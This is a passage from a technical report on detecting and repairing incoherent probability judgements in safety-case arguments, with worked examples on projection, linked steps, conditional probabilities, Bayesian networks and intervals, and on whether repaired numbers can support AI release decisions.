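Projection needs a list of possible worlds, and the reading of each step determines that list. The running example has assumed that A and B together imply C. The next table repairs the same stated numbers, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, under other readings, using squared distance and equal weights:

| Reading of the step | What C must be, given A and B | Repaired A, B, C |
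|---|---|---|
| A and B together imply C | at least 0.85 | 0.900, 0.850, 0.750 |
| C is true exactly when A and B both are | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.900, 0.850, 0.750 |
| A alone implies C, and so does B | at least 0.95 | 0.850, 0.850, 0.850 |
| A and B each cover half the risk | exactly 0.925 | 0.875, 0.825, 0.850 |

If the threshold for release were 0.80, the top claim would fail under the first two readings and pass under the others. Whether the judgements conflict can also depend on the reading. A direct judgement of 0.92 for C would be coherent if A and B together imply C, too high if C needs both, and too low if either alone is enough.

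In the last row, A and B are conditional probabilities, each about one part of the risk. The accuracy guarantee for ordinary claims does not automatically apply to them, because a conditional claim about one part has no truth value if the other part arises instead.

A further difficulty is that a repair that assumes independence can reduce accuracy. If C is true exactly when A and B both are, and A and B are independent, the probability of C must equal the product of the probabilities of A and B. The assessments that satisfy this form a curved surface, which isn't convex. The point on it nearest to the stated numbers is about 0.899 for A, 0.846 for B and 0.760 for C. If only A turns out to be true, moving to that point raises the total Brier penalty from 1.3025 to about 1.3036. It is safer to leave independence out of the repair and treat it as a separate judgement that might be wrong.

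Writers often don't state how a step should be read. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way of drawing these arguments, leaves experts to decide whether a parent needs all its subclaims or only one. Two reviewers could look at the same diagram and disagree about whether the same numbers are coherent. The team should therefore record how each step should be read, along with the weights, before anyone states a probability.

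### Counterexamples and missing validation

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence. Most of the proposals offered only a worked example with a plausible result as evidence. One reported an experiment with 31 master's students, and another a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway found that nine of the methods each gave implausible results in some cases. The other three had no suitable worked example for them to build on.

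One of their arguments covers 21 hazards. If the evidence about one hazard turns strongly negative, the calculated support for safety falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, because the other hazards outweigh it. When they relabel 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the support drops to 0.08. Another method gives 89.5% confidence in a system when the assessor is 85% sure that the list of hazards is complete, and still gives 86.4% when the assessor is only 0.1% sure.

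Bloomfield and Rushby answer that such cases never reach the probability calculation, because reviewers first decide whether the argument is sound and would reject a subclaim with strong evidence against it. The new method also multiplies by the confidence in the sideclaim, so an incomplete hazard list has a much larger effect. With 90% confidence in the combined subclaims, confidence in the parent claim is 76.5% if confidence in the sideclaim is 85%, but only 0.09% if it is 0.1%.

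The check for soundness catches a subclaim that is clearly bad, but a mediocre one could get through. Suppose 19 equally weighted subclaims have confidence of 0.99 and one has 0.80. The average is 0.98, which hides the weak one, while subtracting the sum of doubts from 1 gives 0.61. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the older rules remain useful as warnings of this kind. Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 leaves its users to set thresholds, such as how weak a subclaim may be before reviewers reject it.

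Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example in which relabelling changes the average confidence. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten subclaims with 95% each raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived, because partitions should follow natural divisions and smaller pieces of evidence would each justify less confidence. A simpler answer is to keep the shares of risk fixed. If the ten pieces divide the original half of the risk between them, the result stays at 72.5% however many pieces there are.

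None of these replies addresses Graydon and Holloway's main complaint, which is that nobody has shown that the calculated numbers are trustworthy. Graydon and Holloway propose testing whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Barrett and colleagues' panel did fairly well on repeatability, with a standard deviation of 4 to 7 points across ten runs. But Graydon and Holloway note that a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

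Practitioners share these doubts. Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024). Only one had a positive view of quantitative methods, and 13 had negative views. A repair starts from the same kind of numbers, and making them coherent cannot show that they measured anything.

### Methods that record ignorance separately

A probability of 0.5 can mean that a thousand tests gave evenly balanced results or that nobody has run any tests. Two rival families of methods distinguish these cases.

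Dempster–Shafer theory divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possibilities. For a claim C, an assessor might put 0.70 on "C is true", 0.10 on "C is false" and 0.20 on "either". The belief in C is then 0.70, and its plausibility, which is one minus the belief that C is false, is 0.90. With no evidence, C and its negation would both have a belief of zero, which matches how Barrett and colleagues use a confidence of zero.

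Subjective logic describes a claim with four numbers, as Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*. They are belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a, which is the probability the claim would have without evidence. The first three add up to 1. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations, they are usually

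b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2)

and the corresponding probability is b + a × u. In an example from Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, a system for detecting traffic cones finds 2,334 cones and misses 106. Belief is about 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty only 0.001. They then increase the uncertainty by hand, because the count says nothing about the quality of the test data.

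Herd, Kelly and colleagues extend this to whole arguments, with separate operations for steps that need every subclaim, steps that need only one, and several sources of evidence about the same claim. They also give each inference two opinions, one about the parent claim if the premise is true and one about it if the premise is false. This lets an assessor say that the parent might well hold even if the premise fails, a possibility the product rule leaves out.

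Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods suit evidence better than they suit logical reasoning. They also complain that researchers have proposed many rules for combining beliefs without agreeing on one. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) mark each claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. If the sideclaim is false or uncertain, the parent claim becomes uncertain. This leaves nothing to project, but a decision-maker can't tell a small doubt from a large one. The method has not yet been applied to a real case.

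Before repairing a list, the team needs to know whether each assessor gave a probability or a belief. If the 0.70 for C in the running example is a belief, with 0.10 of disbelief and 0.20 of uncertainty, C's probability could be from 0.70 to 0.90. That range includes the required 0.85, so the three numbers need not conflict. With a base rate of 0.5, C's probability would be 0.80 and the shortfall would be 0.05 instead of 0.15. Projecting the 0.70 as if it were a probability would treat missing evidence as evidence against the claim.

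## Repairing claims that share subclaims or evidence

In a safety case with many steps, the parent claim of one step is usually a subclaim of another. Repairing each step separately can then fail, because changing the probability of a shared claim to make one step coherent may make the other incoherent.

### Two linked steps

Suppose that C, the parent claim in the running example, and another subclaim, D, together imply the top claim, T. The assessor gives D 0.95 and T 0.60. The lower step, from A and B to C, still has its excess of 0.15. The upper step, from C and D to T, is also incoherent, because 0.70 + 0.95 − 0.60 is 1.05, which exceeds the limit of 1.

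With squared distance and equal weights, repairing the lower step gives A 0.90, B 0.85 and C 0.75. But raising C doubles the excess in the upper step to 0.10. Repairing the upper step then gives C 0.717, D 0.917 and T 0.633. This breaks the lower step again, because 0.90 + 0.85 − 0.717 = 1.033, which is above 1. Starting with the upper step also fails, because repairing the lower step afterwards raises C and breaks the upper step again.

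A joint repair corrects both steps at once. Let λ be the amount by which the lower step's correction moves each of its three claims, and μ the same for the upper step. The lower step raises C and the upper step reduces it, so the repaired numbers are

A = 0.95 − λ, B = 0.90 − λ, C = 0.70 + λ − μ, D = 0.95 − μ, T = 0.60 + μ

Requiring a + b − c and c + d − t to equal exactly 1 gives two equations:

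3λ − μ = 0.15

3μ − λ = 0.05

The solution is λ = 0.0625 and μ = 0.0375, so the joint repair sets A to 0.8875, B to 0.8375, C to 0.725, D to 0.9125 and T to 0.6375. Both corrections are positive, so both steps need correcting. If one were negative, the assessor would drop that step's equation and solve the other alone. The repair is unique because Hess and Levine's proof covers any list of claims, however many steps connect them.

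### Repeating the local repairs

Solving for all the corrections together becomes harder as the argument grows. The group-by-group algorithm that Predd and colleagues used on their five panels avoids this. Here each step is a group, and each pass repairs the lower step and then the upper one:

| Numbers | A | B | C | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.9500 | 0.9000 | 0.7000 | 0.9500 | 0.6000 |
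| After one pass | 0.9000 | 0.8500 | 0.7167 | 0.9167 | 0.6333 |
| After two passes | 0.8889 | 0.8389 | 0.7241 | 0.9130 | 0.6370 |
| After three passes | 0.8877 | 0.8377 | 0.7249 | 0.9126 | 0.6374 |
| Joint repair | 0.8875 | 0.8375 | 0.7250 | 0.9125 | 0.6375 |

Each pass cuts the remaining error to a ninth. Predd and colleagues prove that the numbers always converge to a list in which every group is coherent, and that no pass increases the total Brier penalty in any world. So if an assessor stops early, the numbers are still slightly incoherent, but they are at least as accurate in total as the stated ones.

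The limit is not always the nearest such list. The theorem behind the algorithm guarantees the nearest list only when the constraints are equations. In the example, each step was still incoherent every time the algorithm returned to it, so the inequalities behaved like equations. When two steps push a shared claim in the same direction, the limit can differ from the nearest list.

Suppose A supports two parent claims. A and B imply C, with the usual numbers, and A and E imply F, with E at 0.90 and F at 0.60. Repairing the step to C first reduces A to 0.90, and repairing the step to F then reduces it to 0.833. The second reduction alone would have resolved much of the first conflict, so B and C have moved further than necessary. The algorithm still stops, because both steps are now coherent.

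| Method | A | B | C | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.600 |
| Step to C first | 0.833 | 0.850 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Step to F first | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 0.683 |
| Nearest coherent | 0.850 | 0.875 | 0.725 | 0.825 | 0.675 |

Dykstra's algorithm fixes this by storing the last correction made for each step and undoing it before repairing that step again. On the second pass, it returns B to 0.90 and C to 0.70 and adds 0.05 back to A, which makes A 0.883. The excess in the step to C is then 0.083, so each claim moves by 0.028 instead of 0.05, and C becomes 0.728. Further passes converge to the nearest coherent numbers.

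The difference in accuracy is small. The nearest numbers reduce the total Brier penalty by at least 0.0225, and repairing the step to C first reduces it by at least 0.0208. But changing only the order of repairs moves C between 0.722 and 0.750, which could determine whether it meets a threshold. Dykstra's algorithm gives the same result in any order, though it has to store one correction per step.

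The choice of groups also matters. The algorithm averages the judgements if each group contains only repeated judgements of a single claim, and computes the full projection if one group contains every claim. The small groups that Predd and colleagues use lie in between. Jones (2011), in *Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments*, objects that such compromises generally give incoherent results. His own shortcut divides up the worlds instead of the claims. It always produces a coherent list, which may not be the nearest one, and he gives a limit on how much worse it can be.

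### Trees and loops

Coherence in every step guarantees coherence overall if the argument is a tree, meaning that the steps link up without forming a loop and neighbouring steps share only one claim. The two linked steps show why. Take one distribution for A, B and C and another for C, D and T that agree on the probability of C. Settle C first, then choose A and B according to the first distribution and D and T according to the second. The result is a single distribution that gives all five claims their stated probabilities. For the joint repair, it assigns these shares to four worlds:

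| True claims | Share |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D and T | 0.6375 |
| A, B and C | 0.0875 |
| A and D | 0.1625 |
| B and D | 0.1125 |

The same procedure extends to a longer tree one step at a time, so a reviewer can check a tree-shaped argument by hand, using one inequality per step.

This guarantee fails when the claims form a loop. Suppose three tests, X, Y and Z, each pass or fail a system, and an assessor gives a probability of 0.8 to each of the claims "X and Y differ", "Y and Z differ" and "X and Z differ". The probabilities for any two of these claims are coherent, so repairing the claims in pairs would change nothing. But if X differs from Y and Y differs from Z, then X and Z must agree, because there are only two possible results. At most two of the claims can be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2, and the assessor's add up to 2.4. The joint repair lowers each probability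 to 2/3.

A shared subclaim creates a loop in a safety case. Suppose subclaim S, that the test environment resembles real use, supports both A and B. S and U together imply A, S and V together imply B, and A and B imply C as before. An assessor gives these probabilities:

| Claim | S | U | V | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Doubt | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

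Every step passes its own check, because no parent claim has more doubt than its subclaims combined. But C can be false only if S, U or V is false, so its doubt can be at most 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.11, and its probability must be at least 0.89. The step-by-step check misses this because it counts the doubt about S twice, once through A and once through B. The joint repair lowers S, U and V by 0.01 each, to 0.95, 0.98 and 0.93, raises C by 0.01 to 0.86, and leaves A and B unchanged.

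This also affects teams that apply the sum-of-doubts rule one step at a time to calculate confidence. The rule would give C 0.85, which is a valid lower bound but an incoherent probability. The error is cautious here, but it grows with the number of branches that rely on S.

Two steps that share a pair of subclaims can have the same problem even if those subclaims have no claim below them in common. Suppose two safeguards each have a probability of 0.90 of working. An assessor gives 0.88 to the claim that both work and 0.98 to the claim that at least one works. Each figure alone is coherent with the two 0.90s, but together they are incoherent, because they add up to 1.86 and should add up to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. If both safeguards work with probability 0.88, the chance that at least one works is 0.92, and the chance that both fail is 0.08 instead of 0.02.

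The linear program over all the worlds finds these conflicts, provided the form includes the shared claim. If nobody thought to state S, no coherence test can detect the double counting. A team should look for evidence that several branches use, such as one test log or one expert's report, and add a claim about its reliability to the form.

For large arguments, a junction tree avoids listing every world. It arranges overlapping groups of claims in a tree, and neighbouring groups must give the same joint probabilities to the claims they share, not just the same probability to each claim. The example with S needs four groups: S, U and A; S, V and B; S, A and B; and A, B and C. None has more than eight worlds. The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the largest group, so a few loops add little, but a densely cross-linked argument may need nearly all its claims in one group. Predd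 and colleagues leave open whether a junction tree could carry out the full projection.

### Conditional probabilities

Some safety claims are conditional, such as the claim that staff will revise the safety case in time if monitoring detects an attack. A fixed conditional probability causes no difficulty because, as Jones shows, it is a linear constraint on the worlds' shares. For example, if the probability of E given H is 0.81, the probability of "E and H" must be 0.81 times the probability of H.

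The problem is harder when a repair may also change the 0.81, because the constraint then multiplies two unknowns and the coherent set is generally no longer convex. *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments* (Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari, 2009) gives an example with three probabilities: C given A, C given B, and C given that A or B is true.

To see what goes wrong, let A and B be hazards and let C be the claim that the system copes. Two reviewers disagree about which hazard is common and which one the system handles well:

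| Reviewer | Copes, given A | Copes, given B | Copes, given A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Each reviewer is coherent, because the hazard that the system handles well could account for nearly all incidents. The average is incoherent. If q₁ and q₂ are the first two probabilities, the third can be at most

(q₁ + q₂ − 2q₁q₂)/(1 − q₁q₂)

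which is 0.67 when both are 0.50. With unconditional probabilities, averaging coherent reviewers who judge the same claims always gives a coherent result. Without convexity, the proof that there is only one nearest coherent list also fails, and software that improves its answer in small steps may stop at a list that is not the nearest.

Capotorti and colleagues avoid this by measuring distance differently. They take the binary KL divergence for each conditional probability and multiply it by the probability of its condition:

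P(H₁) f(q₁, p₁) + … + P(Hₙ) f(qₙ, pₙ)

where pᵢ is the stated probability given condition Hᵢ, and qᵢ is the repaired one. The candidate distribution supplies both qᵢ and P(Hᵢ), and counts only worlds in which at least one condition is true. This total is convex in the worlds' shares, even though the set of coherent conditional probabilities is not convex. The repaired numbers are unique if every condition has a positive probability at the minimum. For the averaged reviewers, the method gives 0.60, 0.60 and 0.75.

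A drawback of the weighting is that the method can reduce the penalty for a conflict by assigning a low probability to one of the conditions, which gives less weight to the judgements that depend on it. In a safety case, that could mean understating the probability of a rare hazard because the judgements about it are hard to reconcile. Including the probability of each hazard on the form would limit this effect.

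### Conditions with probability zero

The formula for a conditional probability divides by the probability of the condition, so it gives no answer when that probability is zero. In *Coherent conditional probabilities and proper scoring rules*, Gilio and Sanfilippo (2011) discuss an assessor who assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, under the same condition, to two events that cannot both happen. Schervish and colleagues use a definition that counts this assessment as coherent, because the condition might have probability zero and every bet conditional on it would then be called off. Gilio and Sanfilippo use a stricter definition that rules out this assessment.

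The stricter definition suits safety cases better. Even if a developer is almost certain that an emergency shutdown will never be necessary, it should not assign a probability of 0.9 to "staff will shut the system down if necessary" and 0.7 to "staff will leave it running if necessary".

A repair can also give a condition probability zero. Capotorti and colleagues then keep the repaired numbers for the conditions with positive probability and solve the problem again for the rest. They call these rounds "zero layers", and each round settles at least one more number. *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets* (Baioletti and Capotorti, 2023) uses these layers in a method whose memory use grows polynomially with the size of the problem, whereas methods based on probabilistic satisfiability need exponential memory.

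### Accuracy of conditional repairs

Gilio and Sanfilippo prove a version of the accuracy theorem for conditional probabilities, in which a conditional probability incurs a penalty only when its condition turns out true. For any bounded, continuous proper scoring rule, an assessment is coherent exactly when no other assessment does at least as well in every world.

Their proof finds a better assessment for every incoherent one, but the better assessment may itself be incoherent. The proof projects the stated numbers onto a convex region. The region's shape depends on those numbers, because the proof uses the stated probability as a stand-in whenever a condition is false. For the averaged reviewers, projecting with squared distance gives 0.565, 0.565 and 0.753. These have a lower total penalty than the stated numbers whichever hazard occurs and whether or not the system copes. But they are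 still incoherent, because with 0.565 for each hazard, the third number can be at most 0.722.

Repeating the projection with the new numbers reduces the penalty further each time. In this example, the numbers settle at about 0.578, 0.578 and 0.732, which are coherent and still have a lower penalty than the stated ones in every world where a hazard occurs. The repair by Capotorti and colleagues also lowers the total penalty under the logarithmic score, by at least 0.059 in each of those worlds. Gilio and Sanfilippo's theorem does not cover the logarithmic score because that score is unbounded.

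A repair that improves accuracy can therefore still exist when assessors give conditional probabilities, but it is harder to find and check. This is another reason to ask for unconditional probabilities when assessors can judge them.

### Assumed independence

An independence constraint also multiplies unknown probabilities together, but there is less reason to enforce it. Suppose C is true exactly when A and B are both true, and an assessor gives A 0.50, B 0.50 and C 0.35. These numbers are coherent, because C can be anywhere from 0 to 0.50 given those values for A and B. But they imply that A and B are not independent, since independence would require C to be 0.25.

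Changing C to 0.25 is a modelling choice that projection cannot justify. The stated numbers are already coherent, so no alternative can score at least as well in every world. The change raises the Brier penalty for C from 0.4225 to 0.5625 if C is true and lowers it from 0.1225 to 0.0625 if C is false. The change improves the expected score only if the evidence supports a probability for C below 0.30.

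The 0.35 may also contain information that the change would destroy. Let A be the claim that staff notice an incident, and B the claim that they follow the shutdown protocol. Suppose there is an even chance that the staff are well trained. Each claim has a probability of 0.80 if they are and 0.20 if they are not, and the two claims are independent given the quality of training. Overall, A and B each have a probability of 0.50, but the probability that both are true is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. An assessor who vaguely senses that one cause affects both claims could easily give 0.35.

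The training example also shows that the independent assessments do not form a convex set. Both (0.80, 0.80, 0.64) and (0.20, 0.20, 0.04) satisfy independence, but their midpoint, (0.50, 0.50, 0.34), does not.

Conditional independence can divide the permitted set into pieces. Jones considers three events that can never all happen, and assumes that the first and third are independent given the second. If the second happens, the first and third cannot both happen, so independence means that at least one of them must have probability zero given the second. The permitted set is then the union of two pieces, one for each possibility. The repaired probabilities must lie in one of these pieces, and a small change in the stated numbers could move them to the other.

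Jones also proves that if every combination of truth values is possible, claims can have any separate probabilities and still be independent. Assuming independence matters only when the form includes a claim about how they combine, or when some combination of truth values is logically impossible. Both are common in safety cases.

### Building dependence in from the start

A Bayesian network avoids the need for repair by using only the probabilities required to define a distribution. Arrows run to each claim from the claims it directly depends on, and they never form a cycle. Each claim has a table giving the probability that it is true for every combination of truth values of those claims. The probability of a world is the product of one factor per claim, which is the matching table entry if the claim is true in that world and 1 minus that entry if it is false. These products are never negative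 and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and all probabilities calculated from it are coherent.

In the training example, the network has arrows from training to A and to B. The assessor supplies five numbers: 0.50 for good training, and 0.80 and 0.20 for each of the two claims. The 0.34 follows from these, so nobody has to judge it directly.

Bloomfield and Rushby's network for software testing shows how much a shared source can matter. A specification guides both the program and the oracle, the standard that testers use to judge the results. In their invented figures, the specification is correct with probability 0.99. If it is correct, the program is correct with probability 0.99 and the oracle with probability 0.95. If it is wrong, these fall to 0.50 and 0.02. The program and the oracle are then both wrong with probability

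0.99 × 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.0054

If the two faults were independent, the probability of a faulty program being judged by a faulty standard would be 0.0149 × 0.0593, or about 0.0009. The shared specification makes this combination, the most dangerous one, six times as likely.

Coherence does not prevent this error, because a network without the specification would be just as coherent and would give the lower figure. Every missing arrow is an independence assumption that someone has to justify from knowledge of the system.

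The tables can also become very large. A claim with ten subclaims needs 1,024 entries. If the subclaims together imply the claim, logic fixes only the entry for the case where all ten are true. The assessor could use one probability for all the other cases, but that assumes it makes no difference which subclaims are false or how many.

Like other methods that calculate confidence from the subclaims up, a network leaves out any direct judgement of the top claim. Changing the tables to match a reviewer's differing judgement would again mean adjusting several unknowns that are multiplied together. The team would do better to record the direct judgement beside the network's figure and investigate why they differ.

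Probabilistic dependency graphs, which are related to Bayesian networks, can represent conflicting probabilities in one model. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, part of its research agenda, suggests them as one possible tool for turning informal arguments into formal ones. The agenda also lists keeping probability estimates coherent across levels of abstraction as an open problem. A safety case needs this coherence whenever assessors estimate probabilities for both its detailed subclaims and its top claim.

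## Whether a repaired number can support a safety decision

In the running example, the repair raises the probability of C from the assessor's 0.70 to 0.75. Whether a developer can use 0.75 to support a release depends on what "sound" means for a repair. It could mean that the repaired numbers are consistent with one another, that they are more accurate overall, or that they don't overstate the top claim. Projection always makes the numbers consistent, and with the matching scoring rule it also improves their total accuracy in every world on the list. But a release decision may depend on C alone, and the accuracy guarantee doesn't apply to individual claims.

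For safety, it matters most to avoid overstating the probability of the top claim, because an overstatement can lead a developer to release a dangerous system. We can't tell whether 0.75 is too high for C without examining the evidence for C, but we can work out whether a repair raises or lowers the probability of the top claim.

### Why repair raises the top claim

When A and B together imply C, the three probabilities conflict only if C's is too low, so unweighted projection raises C from 0.70 to 0.75. The same holds for a whole argument built from such steps, provided the top claim, T, appears only as a conclusion. Changing T from false to true in a possible world cannot break an implication, so the result is also a possible world. Raising only T's probability therefore keeps a coherent list coherent.

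Moving to the nearest coherent list can't lower T. If it did, restoring T's stated probability would keep the list coherent and bring it closer to the original. This holds for any distance that sums a separate term for each claim, whatever the weights. At a fixed threshold, such a repair can therefore turn a fail into a pass but not the reverse. Only a method that allows for correlated errors, like the one Lindley and colleagues describe, can lower T.

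This one-sidedness creates a bias even when the assessors' errors are balanced. Suppose two assessors both give A 0.95 and B 0.90, but one gives C 0.70 and the other gives it 1.00. Their average for C is 0.85. The second assessor's judgements are coherent, so projection doesn't change them. It raises the first assessor's 0.70 to 0.75, which raises the average to 0.875.

Repair can lower the probability of the parent claim C if C is true exactly when subclaims A and B are both true, because C then cannot be more probable than either subclaim. If an assessor gave C 0.98, minimising squared distance would move B and C to 0.94 and leave A at 0.95. If A and B merely imply C, 0.98 is coherent and repair leaves it unchanged. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a method by Cyra and Górski that uses one kind of step when the subclaims are all necessary and another when they are not.

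The wording of the claims determines which kind of step applies. In the cyber-misuse case that Barrett and colleagues examine, one subclaim is that the system would not help conventional attackers even without safeguards. This is stronger than the top claim needs, because if it is false, working safeguards could still keep the risk acceptable and the top claim true. Strong subclaims produce a step in which repair can only raise the top claim's probability, even though they look cautious.

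Whether 0.75 is risky also depends on what it replaces. A developer who ignored the reviewer and calculated C from A and B would report 0.85, which is less cautious than the repaired figure.

### The doubt behind a low rating

If the step from A and B to C also needs a sideclaim, S, the stated numbers are coherent as long as S has a probability of 0.85 or lower. Above that, the excess is the amount by which S exceeds 0.85, and squared distance with equal weights spreads it over four claims:

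| Probability of S | Excess | Repaired C |
|---|---|---|
| S not on the form | 0.15 | 0.750 |
| 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.738 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.725 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.713 |
| 0.85 or lower | none | 0.700 |

Leaving S off the form gives the highest value for C. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the conditions recorded in sideclaims are often the main source of residual doubt in an argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example safety case for a company called RobotCorp. That case is not expected to be logically valid while it is still in development. At that stage, a repair that treats every step as certain assumes something the case's writers do not yet believe.

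A and B are both true with a probability of at least 0.85, and C is true with a probability of only 0.70. If these are the assessor's real opinions, the excess of 0.15 is also the smallest chance the assessor can give to both subclaims holding while C is false. In a safety case, that would be the chance that the system is unsafe even though everything the developer checked is fine.

Projection removes this possibility because the list of worlds excludes it. If the assessor's original numbers were right, the repair would increase the expected Brier total by 0.0075, the same amount by which it is guaranteed to reduce the total if the implication is certain.

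Bloomfield and Rushby give the Challenger disaster as an example of reliance on numbers suppressing judgement. Engineers were seriously concerned about how the space shuttle's O-ring seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on quantitative estimates that understated the uncertainty. An assessor filling in a form may be able to express that kind of concern only by giving the top claim a low rating. Bloomfield and Rushby's own method handles such concerns better, because assessors can record a residual concern even if they cannot say which part of the argument it affects. If the risk it poses is above an agreed threshold, the team must treat it as a defeater and resolve it before relying on the case.

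### What a repair reveals

The best reason to run a projection is that it helps locate conflicting judgements. An assessor who enters sixty probabilities is unlikely to notice that five of them conflict. Squared-distance projection doesn't change the probability of a claim that has no logical link to the conflict, so the claims whose probabilities change form a short list for discussion. *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) measures conflict in this way. It gives each statement two variables, one for an increase and one for a decrease in its probability, and finds the smallest changes that make the whole set consistent.

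A reviewer with limited time can also use the sizes of the corrections to decide what to check first. In the earlier example with two linked steps, the step to C needed a larger correction than the step to T, so the reviewer should start with the step to C. This is probably worthwhile, since Potash found that larger conflicts tended to go with larger errors.

The corrections don't show which claim is wrong, because with equal weights the repair changes A, B and C by the same amount, whichever of them was mistaken. The output is most useful as a list of questions. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly see numerical assessment as a second view of an argument that can prompt reviewers to re-examine its logic.

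### Going back to the assessors

Instead of changing the numbers, the team could show the assessor what they imply. In the running example, the team could ask, "Your answers imply at least a 15% chance that A and B are true and C is false. Is that what you think?"

An assessor who says yes and can explain why has found a missing sideclaim or subclaim, which the team can add to the form. One who says yes but can't explain why has a residual concern to record. One who says no can revise whichever number now looks least convincing. Each answer gives the team new information, whereas projection only adjusts the numbers already on the form.

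Barrett and colleagues recommend bringing in people from inside and outside the company explicitly to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Conflicting probability judgements are a natural place for them to start.

An assessor who is told that 0.70 "breaks" the form may feel pressure to agree and change it to 0.85. The warning is then lost, just as it would be with a bad repair. The question should therefore not suggest that C is the mistake, and the team should keep the first answers on file. Asking again also takes time and may not resolve anything. If three specialists each stand by their own number, the team needs another way to report the disagreement.

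### Bounds from trusted claims

A team can keep the numbers it trusts and calculate what they imply about the rest, instead of compromising between all of them. If it trusts A and B, C must be between 0.85 and 1. If it trusts A and C, B can be at most 0.75, and if it trusts B and C, A can be at most 0.80. In the last two cases, the conflict is a warning about a subclaim.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, calculate only a lower limit on the conclusion's probability, so assessors do not have to estimate how probable the conclusion is when some premises are false. They consider such estimates difficult and often impossible to make. They also consider them of no practical use, because a conclusion that can be true when a premise is false must have had more premises than it needed. The cyber-misuse case suggests otherwise, because its subclaim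 about attackers is relevant but stronger than the top claim requires.

Lower limits can be surprisingly weak. In *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic*, Logan (2026) imagines a programmer who is 60% sure that one part of a program meets its specification and 60% sure about another part. Logan concludes that, without further information, the programmer should be no more than 20% sure that the combined program meets their combined specification. The two doubts of 40% add up to 80%, which leaves 20%. This is the most that the two judgements guarantee, but higher figures would also be coherent, because the combined program could succeed even if one part fails to meet its own specification.

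A lower limit can also be too high. The limit of 0.85 for C is 0.15 above the direct judgement, and it is the worst case only if the step works. When the sideclaim S is included with probability s, the limit is s − 0.15, or 0.75 if s is 0.90. A team that uses bounds should therefore put every sideclaim on the form before calculating them.

### Intervals

Assessors can also give ranges. The earlier discussion of weights used 0.93 to 0.97 for A, 0.85 to 0.95 for B and 0.60 to 0.80 for C. Biazzo and Gilio (2005), in *Some theoretical properties of interval-valued conditional probability assessments*, use a standard that accepts a set of ranges if at least one coherent list fits inside them. These ranges pass because 0.93, 0.85 and 0.78 are coherent together, so the conflict in the running example disappears when the assessor gives these ranges instead of single numbers.

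Biazzo and Gilio also describe a "least-committal" correction, which removes from each range the values that cannot appear in any coherent list of probabilities drawn from the ranges. Here it gives 0.93 to 0.95 for A, 0.85 to 0.87 for B and 0.78 to 0.80 for C. Despite its name, the correction raises the bottom of C's range from 0.60 to 0.78. A developer who reported only the corrected range would hide most of the assessor's doubt about the top claim.

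If no coherent list fits inside the ranges, the team can widen them until one does. *Consolidating Probabilistic Knowledge Bases via Belief Contraction* (De Bona, Finger and colleagues, 2016) describes repairs that can lower a lower limit or raise an upper limit, but never tighten either. In its example, a website puts the chance of rain at 60% or more, and a friend at 30% or less. The smallest possible loosening makes the two limits meet at a single value, but that value can be anywhere from 30% to 60%, so the choice of distance matters here too.

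In the running example, with squared distance, this method widens A to 0.90–0.95, B to 0.85–0.90 and C to 0.70–0.75. This is better than reporting 0.75 alone because it keeps the original 0.70 visible. But the only coherent list within these ranges is the ordinary repair. A range of 0.70–0.85 for C would be more informative for a decision, because it covers every way of weighting the three claims. A cautious decision-maker could then require the lower end to meet the threshold.

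### A repair that never raises a claim

Another option is to find the nearest coherent list in which no claim has a higher probability than the assessor stated. In the running example, the whole correction then has to come from lowering A and B, which gives A 0.875, B 0.825 and C 0.70. For a single step, this is the same as giving C an extremely large weight.

The closest published method seems to be one for correcting lower probabilities. In *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence*, Quaeghebeur treats each number as a commitment that the probability is at least that high, and corrects incoherent commitments only downwards. If the assessor commits to at least 0.95 for A and 0.90 for B, the commitment for C should be at least 0.85. If it is lower, this method would lower the commitments for A and B instead of raising the one for C.

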